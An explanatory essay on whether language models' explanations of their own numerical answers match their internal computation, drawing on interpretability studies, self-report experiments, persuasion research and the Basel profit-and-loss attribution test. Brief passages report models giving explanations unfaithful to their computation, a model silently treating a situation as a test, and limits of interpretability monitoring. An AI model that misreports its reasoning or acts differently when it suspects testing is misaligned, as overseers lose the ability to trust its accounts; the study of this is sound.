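With only company totals, a faithful answer would be that revenue fell by $7.5 billion, that the operating margin fell from 26.65 to 23.71 percent, and that the data do not show which regions or products were responsible. The benchmark gives no credit for acknowledging this limit in the data.

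## When the model explains its own numerical answer

Language models also produce numbers of their own, such as a sum, a revenue forecast or a credit rating. When a manager asks where such a number came from, the model gives a *self-explanation*, an account of why it gave that answer. A reviewer can check a text about another model's scores against the scores themselves, but has no similar data for checking a self-explanation. To be faithful, a self-explanation has to match the computation inside the model, which consists of billions of multiplications that nobody can read directly.

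### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of that computation for one simple sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

The model reaches 95 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path finds only the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

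When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it proves that 95 is correct, but it doesn't match the paths that the researchers found, which contain no carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately, through adjustments that made its answers more accurate.

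*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes in detail the method the researchers used to find the paths. A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network. It produces nearly the same internal values from 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers then traced how the active features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the answer. To find out what the arithmetic features do, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

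Because the tracing describes the substitute, the researchers also changed features in the original model and watched its output. In one test, the model was completing the year in a journal citation. The journal's volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, and the model used its feature for 6 plus 9 to predict the year. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature sets the last digit.

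People's descriptions of the features also need checking. The 6-plus-9 feature was also active in a table of monthly costs that continues with $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues explain this figure as the previous month's $26,880 plus $8,970, but that makes $35,850. The step in the table is $8,940.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from tracing on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the tracing captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The model could have done something closer to carrying in a part they did not trace. The study shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation while relying on a method other than the one it describes, but it does not show how often this happens.

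The mismatch suggests that self-explanations may be *reconstructions*, in which the model writes what a knowledgeable person would say about the question without drawing on whatever produced its answer. They could also contain information about the model that an outsider would lack. A sum is a hard case for the second view because the model can explain it from general knowledge alone.

### Translating internal activity into text

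Tracing paths by hand takes an expert a long time, so researchers have since trained language models to describe internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of internal values into text, and the second has to rebuild the values from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt values are close to the originals.

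A close match means the text contained enough information to recover the values, but some of its sentences may still be false. Although the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, the texts became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts also revealed cases in which the model had treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

A newer method makes checking easier. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a chosen pattern inside another model. Anyone can run an example through the second model and measure how strongly it activates the pattern, but the reader still has to work out what the examples have in common. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on another tool that is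 more reliable than its earlier versions at reading out the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's team moved away from seeking a complete account of how models work, which had proved difficult, and toward research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text now works well enough to build on, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One reason he gives for urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model makes a forecast, the step that determined the number may therefore not appear in its written reasoning.

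A different approach is to build a model whose explanation is part of its computation. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, whose last step adds up contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. Because this step only adds, each output score splits exactly into those contributions, whatever order they are added in. The split does not explain how the earlier layers set the strength of each concept. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

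### Preferences with known weights

Researchers can grade a self-explanation directly only when they already know what drove the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such cases by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to hold preferences that the researchers had chosen at random.

They invented 100 characters, each of whom always made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and +100, and the character picked whichever option had the higher score:

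score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. If Macbeth's weights are +80 on ceiling height and −40 on floor area, he likes high ceilings and prefers small condos to large ones.

The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had them make 50 new choices for each character and used those choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and state how heavily they weighted each attribute. Because these conversations were separate, the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

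| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

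This test is unusually direct because the weights are known. A model explaining an ordinary loan decision can write that income matters more than age and often be right, because that is true of most lenders. Common sense doesn't help to predict Macbeth's preferences, because he is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The original models' guesses in the first row confirm this, as they were almost unrelated to the weights. The test is also quantitative, since a model has to get the sign and relative size of each weight right, as an attribution of revenue growth would have to do for each factor.

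The accuracy is moderate. Based on the squared correlations, GPT-4o's reports accounted for 29 percent of the variance in the weights before the extra training and 55 percent after it. Even perfect reports would have fallen somewhat short of 100 percent, because the researchers had to estimate the weights in use from a limited number of choices. Correlation can also overstate accuracy because it ignores scale. A model that reported exactly half of every weight would still have a correlation of 1.

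The models may have improved partly by learning what the answers should look like, for example that large negative weights are common. But Plunkett and colleagues found that the training also improved the models' reports about their native preferences, which the researchers had not instilled. This makes it less likely that the models learned only a trick for describing the 100 characters.

The experiment is strong evidence that self-explanations do more than repeat common sense, but it does not show how the models arrive at their reports. Plunkett and colleagues do not rule out that learning Macbeth's choices also taught the models a description of Macbeth, which they could state without using the computation that makes the choices.

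### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Nobody knows the true weights behind most answers, so researchers also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. An explanation that reveals how the model decides should have this property, which is called *counterfactual simulatability*.

Suppose a model predicts that a part-time clerk with a master's degree earns less than $50,000, and gives the part-time hours as the reason. Researchers give a second model, the *predictor*, this case and a changed one in which the clerk works full time. It predicts the first model's answer to the changed case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the first model on the changed case and check both predictions.

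Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the results into a normalized gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and in 79 with them, the explanations have eliminated a net 9 of the 30 wrong predictions, a gain of 9 ÷ 30, or 30 percent. They may have corrected 12 wrong predictions and spoiled 3 right ones. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help overall, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor more often than they helped.

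Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as income, employee turnover and bank marketing. Both cases in a pair usually came from real data and differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd combinations that artificial edits create. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors.

Every model's explanations helped predict its answers. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes diagnoses and 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas. Some of the shortfall from 100 percent is unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's gain was 35.6 percent, but even a predictor that knew its most likely answer to every question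 would have reached only 77.8 percent.

For the larger models, about 6 to 9 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the income cases, this was at least 40 percent more common when the person's education changed, but no more common when sex, race or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to put into words how they used relevant information, rather than concealing a bias.

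### Whose explanation helps

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is a sensible comment on the case. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Normalized gain | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
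| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations were better in all five families, by statistically significant margins. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. Part of the advantage could come from private reasoning a model wrote before answering, but the Gemma models, which don't write any, still had a small advantage.

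However, the table also shows that the other models' explanations delivered 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so most of the useful information was available to a model that saw only the case and the answer.

Even the remaining advantage does not prove that a model's explanation draws on the computation behind its answer. Suppose GPT-5 generally gives education more weight than Claude does. That tendency will affect both its answers and any explanation it writes afterwards from scratch, so its reconstruction would explain those answers better than Claude's would. The result shows that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but it does not show where that information came from.

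A simulatability test would also not have detected the mismatch in the addition study. A predictor shown that the model answered 95 to 36 + 59 would predict 96 for 37 + 59, with or without the model's explanation about carrying the 1. The explanation would have no errors to correct, so the formula would divide zero by zero. The test can distinguish between two accounts of a computation only on questions where they imply different answers.

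These results also don't directly cover numerical explanations, because every answer was a choice between two options. Correctly predicting that a loan will be refused does not show that the explanation got the size of any factor's effect right.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Attribution methods, which change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output, are an alternative to self-explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared the two using questions about Wikipedia passages. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages.

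| Type of explanation | Gain in exact predictions, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| Top attribution result, rewritten by a language model | about 2 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

These are plain differences in accuracy, so they can be compared directly with the 3.8 to 10.8 points that Mayne and colleagues found, but not with the normalized gains.

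The gap between the top row and the third fits the idea that explanations written afterwards are often reconstructions. A model reads its own text as it generates more, so reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. However, the step-by-step reasoning may have helped for a simpler reason. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The next question was when that office was founded, so the predictor could tell that the model would decline to answer. This reasoning was useful because it nearly revealed the model's next answer, which has little to do with self-knowledge.

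A transfer test supports this. The Llama model's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that applied to any model reading the passage.

In the attribution results, quoting the most influential sentence in a stiff template helped much more than having GPT-4o mini rewrite the evidence fluently, which is a reason for caution about turning figures into smooth prose. Quoting a single word didn't help either, probably because a reader can't learn enough from one word about what the model used from the passage.

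### Self-explanations of credit decisions

Evidence from finance is more limited. In *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025) of American Express had three small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) classify applicants in a public German credit dataset and explain their decisions. The researchers then checked the explanations of 100 cases by hand.

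Depending on the model and the type of case, 16 to 32 percent of the explanations contained a factual error. Between 52 and 82 percent contained a contradiction, such as presenting a weakness as a reason for a favorable decision. Larger models would probably do better, as they did at describing SHAP values.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that errors in an explanation are related to errors in the decision, which would make a bad explanation a useful warning sign. Their statistics do not support this. They report chi-squared values of up to 96 for groups of 50 cases, but a test of whether two yes-or-no properties are related can't give a value above the number of cases. The published p-values fit a different test, which checks whether four combinations (right or wrong decision, with or without an error in the explanation) are equally common. Those combinations could easily differ in frequency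 even if the two properties were unrelated. In one group, the published figures imply that Llama was right in 3 to 5 of the 8 cases where its explanation had a factual error and in 20 to 22 of the 42 where it didn't, about half in both.

The error rates still show whether an explanation fits the applicant's data and makes sense, but they don't measure whether it is faithful to the model's computation.

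### Asking a model to score its own inputs

A model can also write its self-explanation as numbers. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a routine data-cleaning task, deciding whether two records, such as product listings, describe the same thing. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B to score how much each field in the records influenced the decision.

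To check the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring fields and measured how well the model still matched the records. If those fields drove the decisions, accuracy should fall sharply. The result summarizes the accuracy that remains as more fields are removed, so lower is better. Averaged over ten datasets, self-explanations got between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the model and the prompt. Two methods that calculate scores by altering the records and observing the model's decisions got between 0.03 and 0.09.

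The comparison somewhat favors the calculated scores, because the methods that produce them are designed to detect the kind of effect that the test measures. Still, the test is a reasonable check on the statement "the model number was the most important field", because anyone who reads that will expect the decision to depend on the model number.

The self-reported scores were also unstable. When Teofili and colleagues worded the request in three ways, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of the same fields had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.31 to 0.37, so about a third of the pairs of fields changed order. The new wording may have changed how the model compared the records, so some of the reorderings may not be false reports. The researchers also asked for scores for whole fields and for the individual words in them. The two rankings were almost unrelated for all three models, which is harder to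 excuse.

Even so, the scores had some use. Teofili and colleagues built a combined method that collects the fields a model names most often under the three wordings, then alters only those fields to measure their effects. It was nearly as accurate as altering every field and needed far fewer runs of the model. Self-explanations can therefore work well for identifying fields that may matter, provided someone then tests those fields.

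### Which inputs mattered and which steps the model took

The results fit a mixture in which self-explanations come mostly from general knowledge and partly from information about the particular model, and training can increase the second part. General knowledge alone can't account for the models that reported random weights, and a record of the computation would not include the carried 1.

Models' explanations are probably more reliable about which inputs mattered than about which steps the model took. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report fairly well how much each attribute counted. In the addition study, the model described its procedure incorrectly. So if a model forecasts revenue of 1,700 and explains that it relied mainly on last year's growth in quantity, there is some reason to believe it, though the claim still needs testing. If the model adds that it first projected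 quantity, then applied the price and finally adjusted for the season, there is much less reason to believe it took those steps.

A more decisive experiment would be to alter a known path inside a model and see whether its explanation changes to match. If researchers disabled the path that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to estimate a sum roughly, and the model still described carrying the 1, they could be more confident that the description did not come from that path.

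A finance department can often avoid the problem by having the model write a formula or a short program and running it to get the forecast. The program produces the number, and anyone can read its steps. The department still relies on the model's account only to explain the choices that went into the program, such as a growth rate of 9 percent.

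## Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

Readers' approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful if two premises are true. The first is that readers reward coherent, well-presented text. The second is that a fluent writer can produce such text as easily for a false account as for a true one. A finance department that cannot inspect a model's computation would then learn little about whether an explanation is faithful from whether its managers find it convincing.

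How weak depends on a ratio:

odds of faithfulness after approval = odds before × (share of faithful explanations that readers approve ÷ share of unfaithful explanations that readers approve)

Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, and readers approve 90 percent of the faithful ones and 80 percent of the unfaithful ones. An approved explanation then has a 53 percent chance of being faithful, only slightly above the original 50 percent. If readers instead approve only 10 percent of the unfaithful ones, the chance rises to 90 percent. The strength of approval as evidence therefore depends on how well readers can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

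### The same advice in three styles

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested financial advice for eight situations, each written in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. The facts, figures, core reasoning and recommendation stayed the same, but style affected how good 285 US adults thought the message was and how safe the advice seemed to them. They liked the planner's style best, even without a label naming the source.

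The effect was modest, though. Style, source label and financial situation together explained only 10 to 15 percent of the variance in people's ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Adding their other judgments of the advice raised the share explained to 76 percent for trust and 83 percent for willingness to follow it. These high figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes a text tends to rate it well on every scale.

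Adding text to a chart also makes people rate it more highly. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 people in which explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding of SHAP charts and similar graphics by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust by 0.26. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. They may actually have understood more, since the charts are hard to read, but the experiment measured only their impressions.

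### Arguments for right and wrong answers

The second premise is easy to test, because researchers can ask a model to argue for something false. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to common-sense questions. People then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

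For questions about social situations, an argument in favor of an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers from 2.3 to 2.8. It lowered the average rating of correct answers from 4.1 to 3.8, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem open to doubt. The gap between the two ratings shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, and it shrank by a similar amount for questions about general knowledge.

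GPT-4o could make wrong answers more convincing even on subjects where everyone has some expertise. But people still rated the correct answers higher, so their approval was still some evidence that an answer was correct.

### Explanations of 60 energy forecasts

An explanation that readers rate highly might still help them make decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. An XGBoost model made 60 forecasts, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every forecast using its SHAP values. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored more than 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

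In five experiments with 2,730 judgments, the researchers compared decisions made with and without the explanations. The judges always saw the forecast and its inputs, and in these comparisons they also saw the SHAP values. The judges were the same two language models that had written the explanations. The researchers told them to judge as someone with only a basic knowledge of statistics.

| Correct judgments | Without explanation | With explanation |
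|---|---|---|
| Estimating the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predicting the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimating the error after five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognizing a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognizing a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

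None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. The explanations may still have helped, because three of the four differences are small gains and the margins of error are wide. In the task with changed inputs, the explanations could have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct answer by a fifth to more than doubling them.

Estimating the error was also a poor test. The 60 errors fell into four size categories, with 29 in the same one. A judge who always chose that category would have been right 48 percent of the time, more often than the models were in either of the first two experiments. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why a model predicted 175 kilowatt-hours may not show how far off the prediction will be.

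The control text was an explanation of a different forecast, so it was fluent but irrelevant. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the irrelevant one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. The evidence is only suggestive. The rise with the irrelevant text just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between the two texts doesn't show that their effects are equal.

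Still, it is surprising that the irrelevant text did not make the judges less confident. The example that Lukassen and colleagues print quotes the forecast and several SHAP values, so a similar text about another week would have contradicted the data beside it. The example also says the reader can "reasonably trust" the forecast and suggests a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but the actual error was 33.

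The clearest result was that judges flagged fewer unreliable forecasts when they saw an explanation. The researchers gave the forecasting model past consumption figures that were far too low for winter or far too high for summer, then recalculated the SHAP values and had new explanations written. The judges flagged 30 percent of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15 percent with one. The explanations may well have been faithful, since they described the model's actual calculation, but they presented a calculation based on absurd inputs as if it made sense.

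### What happened with human readers

Lukassen and colleagues suspect people would be even easier to sway than language models. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest human experiment. Its 320 participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

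Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. This matches the results with language models as judges, although Marusich and colleagues had also expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy and found no clear sign that they did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. They showed 125 high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

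| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation in favor | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the explanations in favor were "persuasive but not informative", but their figures are more favorable. The explanations in favor raised the acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4, and the full reasoning didn't raise the acceptance of wrong answers at all. With about 100 judgments behind each figure, differences of several points could be due to chance. Acceptance was still weak evidence, because an answer that people accepted after reading an explanation in favor had only a 56 percent chance of being correct, compared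 with 50 percent for all answers.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer, which bears more directly on faithfulness than whether people could recognize a wrong answer. People said yes for 83 percent of the explanations in favor of the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5 percent of R1's own reasoning traces. Those traces may not be fully faithful either, but R1 did produce them on the way to the answer. Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

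Some studies found that explanations help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. Step-by-step explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. Truss and colleagues cite radiology research in which explanations by language models improved diagnoses. One would expect both results if the explanations mostly contained correct reasoning that readers could follow. The results don't show that readers would have noticed incorrect reasoning.

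### Fund managers on their own results

Fund managers tend to favor themselves in the explanations they write for shareholders. *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance* (Wang, 2024) studied the performance discussions in 15,434 shareholder reports that 1,400 actively managed US stock funds published between 2006 and 2018.

Wang trained a version of GPT-3 to find sentences that explained a gain or a loss. The model then sorted the reasons into internal ones, such as the manager's choice of shares, and external ones, such as the state of the economy. It was right about 90 percent of the time in tests. On average, internal reasons made up 59 percent of the text that explained gains and 17 percent of the text that explained losses.

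Wang then compared sentences within the same report, adjusting for their tone, and found that managers were 40.6 percent more likely to credit internal factors for gains than for losses. This is the study's main finding, and the figure is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, since the raw gap is 42 percentage points. In relative terms, internal reasons were more than three times as common for gains as for losses.

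This gap alone does not prove bias, because a fund may really gain from its manager's choices and lose from bad markets. Wang therefore scored each report higher the more it credited gains to the fund and blamed losses on outside events. If managers were reporting the facts, the link between this score and performance should have been stronger for funds whose holdings differed more from their benchmark. Wang found no significant sign of this. Funds with higher scores also traded more over the next six months and earned lower risk-adjusted returns, which is hard to explain if managers judged their own skill correctly.

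Wang concludes that managers mostly believe what they write. Managers had a reason to slant their reports after poor results, because a high score reduced withdrawals. But scores were higher after good results, when they had no significant effect on withdrawals or new investment. Wang's conclusion seems reasonable, though the evidence about managers' beliefs is indirect.

No investor could have discovered this slant by reading one report, because "our stock selection added to returns" and "value stocks were out of favor" may each be true in any given year. The pattern is visible only across thousands of sentences.

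A language model that accurately summarizes a fund's report will repeat its slant. A model trained on many such reports might also learn to credit gains to skill and blame losses on the market, although Wang did not test this. An attribution table helps correct for this slant because the Brinson formulas calculate gains and losses the same way. If selection was negative, a summary that mentions only a difficult market is incomplete.

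### Narrative bias

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, use the term *narrative bias* for cases where a language model gives a coherent causal explanation that the available evidence does not justify. They argue that training rewards models for fluent and consistent text, not for representing doubt or conflicting signals, so a model given scattered facts about a company tends to join them into one story. Its summary of an earnings call might describe steady growth and omit several small warnings. An investment rationale might fit past markets but fail as soon as conditions change.

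The argument is plausible, but Kong and colleagues did not measure how often models show narrative bias. They rely on other people's research, including a study in which models' summaries tended to make neutral or negative text more positive. Their own data come from a review of 164 papers on language models in finance and a survey that 50 people completed. In the review, no more than 28 percent of the papers discussed any one of five common biases, which is a good reason to study narrative bias but doesn't show how common it is.

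The argument about training also leaves out the training data, which may matter as much as the training method. A model that learns to predict text will learn to write cautiously if the people who wrote the text were cautious. People who write about finance often aren't, as the fund reports show. News explains only a limited share of stock moves, yet market commentators rarely say that a move has no known cause.

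### Judging an explanation by its use

*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that self-explanations can be valuable even though their faithfulness is in doubt. It proposes measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions. This is a better standard than whether people approve of an explanation, because it depends on results. It is also hard to meet, since the explanations that Lukassen and Marusich and their colleagues tested brought no clear gain in accuracy.

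Herrewijnen and colleagues present usefulness as a complement to faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, not as accounts of how a model reached its conclusion. Sarkar (2024) had similarly argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that self-explanations can promote critical thinking but not an understanding of the model.

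These two positions suit different kinds of questions. If a model suggests that sales rose because a competitor closed, a manager can check this against the dates and the sales records, and it doesn't matter how the model came up with the idea. But when a lender tells an applicant why a model refused a loan, the explanation has to match the model's computation. Otherwise, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts that had no effect on the score.

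An explanation meant to help people think should probably include the case against its own conclusion. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. The difference from the other groups was small, but asking a language model for the opposing case takes little effort.

### Readers who can check

The ratio at the start of this section depends on the readers. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that studies of plausibility usually ignore this. Technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong.

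Palod and colleagues' results support the objection. Among people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer, those who said they already knew the answer to the problem judged the AI's answer correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those who could not solve it. People who said they knew the answer did just as well without any explanation, at 80 percent. Their approval was informative because of what they already knew, rather than because the explanation convinced them.

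Expertise helps only if the expert uses it. An accountant who skims forty comments at the end of the month may miss a reversed sign that they would have caught by checking the attribution table.

Readability matters too, since a faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it. Readers' ratings are a sensible way to choose between explanations once somebody has checked their content, but without that check, the highest-rated explanation may only be the best written.

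## How to test an explanation of a numerical outcome

Bank regulators already test whether a model explains a number. A bank can use a standard formula to calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses or, if its supervisor approves, use its own risk models, which usually give a lower figure. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of the international rules for banks, requires each trading desk to pass a *profit and loss attribution test* before the bank can use its models for that desk. The test is meant to show whether the risk model captures the "material drivers" of the desk's results.

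### Two profit figures for each day

The test compares two figures for the desk's daily profit or loss. The *hypothetical* figure comes from revaluing the positions the desk held at the end of the previous day with today's market data, using the same pricing models as the bank's reported results. It leaves out fees and the day's own trades. The *risk-theoretical* figure comes from the risk model, which may cover fewer drivers and price positions more simply. If the risk model lacks a driver, the two figures diverge on days when that driver moves.

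The bank calculates two statistics from the latest 250 trading days, about a year. The *Spearman rank correlation* ranks the days from worst to best in each series and measures how well the two rankings agree. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* compares the two distributions, ignoring the order of the days. It is the largest gap between the two series in the share of days at or below any given profit or loss. A value of 0.08 means that the largest gap is 20 of the 250 days.

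| Zone | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Rank correlation above 0.80 and Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic below 0.09 | Bank can use its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Bank can use its model but needs extra capital |
| Red | Rank correlation below 0.70 or Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic above 0.12 | Bank must use the standard formula |

The extra capital in the amber zone cancels part of the capital the bank saves by using its models. The Basel Committee sets this extra amount as a fraction of the gap between the standard requirement and the modelled one. A desk in the red zone can use the model again only after it reaches the green zone and passes a separate check on how often its losses exceeded the model's predictions.

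Each statistic detects an error that the other misses. A risk model that always reported half of the desk's profit or loss would have a perfect rank correlation. But if daily results follow a normal distribution, its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. A model that produced the right figures on the wrong days would match the distribution exactly, but its rank correlation would be close to zero.

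### Why hedged desks fail

The main criticism of the test is that it becomes harder for desks to pass when they reduce their risk. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of 10 million euros, and the risk model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 million. The rank correlation is about 0.99. The desk then hedges by taking offsetting positions, and the standard deviation of its results falls to 1 million. If the model's error stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone.

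Two consultancies found this effect in simulations. KPMG's *A Statistical Study of the Newly Proposed P&L Attribution Tests* (2018) started with bonds that each passed on their own, with rank correlations above 0.9. A portfolio combining three- and seven-year bonds with an opposite position in a five-year bond failed whenever the two sides roughly balanced. That study used a draft of the rules, but Zanders' *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (2022) found the same problem with the final thresholds. Its simulated desk held 100 options that gain when a share price falls. The desk passed without a hedge, but buying some of the shares as a hedge pushed it into the amber and red zones.

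The criticism shows that the test can discourage hedging, but the test's result may still be correct for the model. Once a desk has hedged away the large moves, its profit consists of small differences, and a model whose errors are as large as those differences doesn't explain them. Any explanation of a small net figure has this problem. If a company has revenue of 1,560 and costs of 1,500, an explanation that gets costs wrong by 2 percent is off by 30, or half the profit.

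KPMG suggests testing the original position and its hedge separately, though it concedes that deciding which positions belong to which side would be somewhat subjective. A model could also pass both tests and still be poor at estimating the difference between the two sides, which is what the desk earns.

Regulators were easing the rule in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) turns the test into a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital until the end of 2029. The Commission's stated reason is that several desks had trouble passing, even where their models may not have been at fault. It planned to apply the change from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that participants at an October workshop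 discussed further changes to the test.

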